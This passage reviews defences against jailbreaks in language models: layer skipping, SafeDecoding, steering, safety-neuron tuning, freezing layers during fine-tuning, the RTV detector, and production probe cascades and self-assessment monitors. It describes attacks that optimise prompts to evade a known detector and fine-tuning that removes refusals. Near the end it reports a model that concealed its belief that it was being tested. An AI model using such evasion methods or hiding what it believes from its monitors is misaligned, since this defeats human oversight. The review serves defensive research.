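| Attention only | 61 | 39 | 92 | 8 |

Most of the 22 failures were persona or role-play prompts that repeat their instructions throughout the text. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that other attacks got through because they spread their influence over many layers, so no single layer crossed the threshold. The test included no optimised strings.

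The 78 successes include truncated, repetitive and incoherent replies, because any reply that wasn't harmful counted as a successful defence. The team chose a model without refusal training so that existing safeguards wouldn't affect the result, but this means the experiment can't show whether skipping layers uncovers a suppressed refusal. The method may simply damage the model's ability to follow the jailbreak. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers for comparison would help test this.

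The classifier also learned to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts, so it may respond to jailbreak formatting more than to harm. Once a classifier flags a jailbreak, a fixed refusal is simpler and more predictable than skipping layers. Skipping would still be worthwhile if it made false alarms less disruptive, since the model might still answer a harmless prompt normally with a layer or two skipped.

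Another option, used by SafeDecoding, is to leave the opposing component alone and raise the probability of refusal words at the output. SafeDecoding was one of the defences that Zhao, Dou and Huang used for comparison. Its developers had noticed that refusal words often remain among the top candidates even when a jailbreak succeeds, which is consistent with something outweighing a refusal. On Vicuna, SafeDecoding cut attack success from 87.3 to 9.5 per cent, but it also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 95.7 to 77.3 per cent. On Llama-2, attack success fell only from 27.1 to 20.0 per cent.

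*Revisiting JBShield* explains that SafeDecoding takes its adjustments from a second model trained on refusals. The extra refusals could come from that model, so these results don't establish that Vicuna itself had a suppressed refusal.

### Strengthening the link from harm to refusal

Steering is the quickest way to test for disconnection. Repeatedly adding the harm direction to Sarvam-30B turned most of its harmful answers into refusals. But Ball and colleagues found that adding a harm direction makes models refuse harmless questions too, so steering needs a rule for when to intervene. JBShield, a 2024–25 defence, steers only when its own detector flags a prompt. It then strengthens a direction for toxic content in the model's activations and weakens a direction associated with jailbreaks.

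Steering directions can be found without labelled prompts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open models with the vectors that individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. These vectors worked about as well as directions from trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons beat keyword search but were usually less accurate than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

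Training can build the link into the weights, so it doesn't have to be applied on every run as steering does. Two methods from 2025 target small sets of MLP neurons. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) identifies neurons that control whether the model refuses. Manipulating them produced an average attack success rate above 97 per cent, which is good evidence that they affect refusal. The paper's training method, SafeTuning, updates only these neurons. It uses safety examples written by the model itself, because text from public datasets can shift the model's general style.

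*NeuroBreak* trains a similar set of neurons on successful jailbreaks, each paired with a stock refusal that names the category of harm. An update took 40 to 55 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and about a minute for a 70-billion-parameter one, so a developer could patch a newly discovered jailbreak almost immediately.

Both methods leave the other neurons fixed to preserve the model's abilities, but a small change can still have wide effects. Arditi and colleagues, for example, removed refusal almost entirely from some models by editing out a single direction. Pairing jailbreaks with stock refusals particularly risks over-refusal, because the model could learn to refuse any request in a jailbreak wrapper if the training set has no harmless requests in the same wrappers. The most informative measure of side effects is therefore the refusal rate on wrapped harmless requests, alongside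 ordinary tests of ability.

A repair also has to survive later training. Many developers let customers fine-tune their models, and fine-tuning on between ten and a hundred harmful examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) examines a defense that finds the layers that matter for safety and freezes them during fine-tuning. Earlier tests of this idea used ordinary instruction data and backdoors, but didn't include an attacker who knows which layers are frozen.

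Freezing the lower layers helped on four of six models when the attacker used few harmful examples. With a hundred examples, refusal fell to nearly zero on all six, and the damage had moved to the layers above the frozen ones. We would expect this if refusal depends on a chain of layers, because damage to the unfrozen layers would still break the chain.

Harmful and harmless prompts remained linearly separable after the attack. The fine-tuning had broken refusal but left recognition intact, another case of disconnection. A repair might therefore need to undo only a small part of the change. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tests this by removing the change's top two singular directions, its strongest independent components. This restored refusal on four models after short fine-tuning runs that changed only attention. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the repair was less effective under ordinary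 variations in the training, and it failed against an attacker who adapted to it.

### Attackers who know the detector

Most success rates so far come from attacks designed without the defence in mind. *Revisiting JBShield* shows that an attacker who knows how a detector works can optimise a prompt to evade it and still obtain a harmful answer.

JBShield's detector checks for toxic content at one layer and for signs of a jailbreak at another, and flags a prompt only if it finds both. Its developers had reported no successful attacks in some settings, but the adapted attack on Llama-3-8B had an average success rate of 46 per cent, and 53 per cent in the strongest of the five main settings. The 53 per cent figure covers only the 88 requests out of 100 for which the attack produced a candidate prompt, so about 47 of the 100 requests got a harmful answer. The version of JBShield that steers the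 model did better, but the attack still succeeded 24 to 31 per cent of the time. Recalibrating the defence with more or fewer examples didn't solve the problem.

The paper's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), reads several layers at once. It takes the cosine between the prompt's vector and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32, for each of the last five tokens. These 15 numbers form a fingerprint. From 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, the team calculated the typical fingerprint of each group and how much it varies. The score for a new prompt is

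$$M = \min(d_{\mathrm{harmless}}, d_{\mathrm{harmful}}),$$

where each $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance, a distance that takes into account how widely the group is spread in each direction. RTV flags a prompt whose fingerprint is unusually far from both groups.

This design needs no examples of jailbreaks. It also treats plain harmful requests as normal, because they resemble the harmful group. RTV therefore relies on the model to refuse those requests and looks only for prompts that fit neither pattern.

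RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 against the attack that defeated JBShield. With its threshold set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it detected all 164 of the attack's prompts, and at 1 per cent it detected 133 (81 per cent). Its results varied more across nine standard attacks, each tested with 50 prompts. At the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, RTV detected 96 to 100 per cent of the prompts from six attacks, 88 per cent of ordinary optimised strings, 72 per cent of prompts from an evolutionary search and only 58 per cent of fluent, automatically rewritten prompts. JBShield detected 77 per cent of the rewritten prompts, but it needs examples of each attack in advance.

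The team then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its fingerprints and threshold. The best attack succeeded on 7 per cent of requests and took 13 times as many optimisation steps as the attack on JBShield. According to the team, RTV is hard to attack because suppressing the refusal signal gives a prompt an unusual fingerprint, while matching a harmless fingerprint tends to strengthen the refusal signal.

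RTV looks much harder to fool than JBShield, but the evidence is limited to one model and two attacks of the same general type. The few successful attacks on RTV finished quickly, after 181 steps on average, so running the same attack for longer might not help much, though a different type of attack might. *Revisiting JBShield* cites earlier work in which attackers defeated other distance-based detectors by directly altering the model's input vectors, and RTV hasn't been tested against this kind of attack.

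### When harmful requests are rare

When harmful prompts are rare, a detector with good error rates can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and a detector flags 90 per cent of the harmful prompts and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts is harmful, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

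$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

When harm is rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. In this example, raising detection from 90 to 100 per cent adds ten true alarms, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent removes about 9,000 false ones. Even with the lower false-alarm rate, only 8 per cent of alarms are correct.

Zhao, Dou and Huang tested their defence on a set of user prompts. It caught 96.1 per cent of the harmful prompts, and 61.2 per cent of the prompts it flagged were harmful. It flagged 7.54 per cent of all prompts, which implies that about 4.8 per cent of the set was harmful and that it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the harmless prompts. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 3 per cent of flagged prompts would be harmful.

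Published false-alarm rates don't always apply to ordinary traffic. Researchers often set them on harmless prompts chosen to be difficult, as with SALO's 10 per cent rate on XSTest, so the rate on everyday requests may be much lower. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, therefore count false alarms on difficult prompts separately from those on ordinary ones, and give the most weight to errors on prompts unrelated to cyberattacks, their topic.

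Developers can also use a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute screens every prompt and a more accurate one checks only those the first has flagged. Suppose the second detector confirms 95 per cent of the 90 true alarms above and 0.5 per cent of the 9,990 false ones. About 86 true alarms and 50 false ones remain, so 63 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct. This assumes that the second detector's error rate holds on the prompts that fooled the first, which are harder than average.

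### Monitors in deployment

Google and Anthropic have both built cascades that start with a probe. A probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the model already computes.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where the harmful part may be a small fraction of the text. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal from that part, and probes that weighted tokens with attention raised too many false alarms. The team got better results by using the highest score of any token, much as SALO does.

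The cascade built by Kramár and colleagues relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. It missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, while sending that model fewer than 10 per cent of prompts. One version had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. These results informed a live deployment in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues state that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

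*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that uses a linear probe to screen every exchange for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier, checks the suspicious exchanges. The probe scores the conversation at each token as the model writes. During training, the team averaged these scores over a sliding window of tokens so that a single odd token wouldn't count as evidence of harm. The probe and the separate classifier seem to make different mistakes, since they worked better together than either did alone.

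In a trial on real traffic that didn't affect users, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier version. It needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that monitors whole exchanges. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it, and none found a universal jailbreak that drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

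A rate of 0.05 per cent means 50 flags in 100,000 exchanges, so a system with that rate couldn't catch 90 harmful prompts in the earlier example. It can flag so few exchanges because it looks for a narrow and very rare kind of request. That rate therefore can't serve as a target for a detector of harm in general.

A monitor can use a model's own assessment of a conversation without reading its activations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to assess the safety of each conversation right after it replies. This takes little extra compute, since the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another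 classifier, so they don't include harm that both missed. Anthropic uses the method as one of several defences, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

Anthropic is also developing monitors for problems other than harmful requests, such as a model that conceals what it is doing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

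*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic now considers such tools more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read only text could therefore miss more. Many monitoring techniques are new, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
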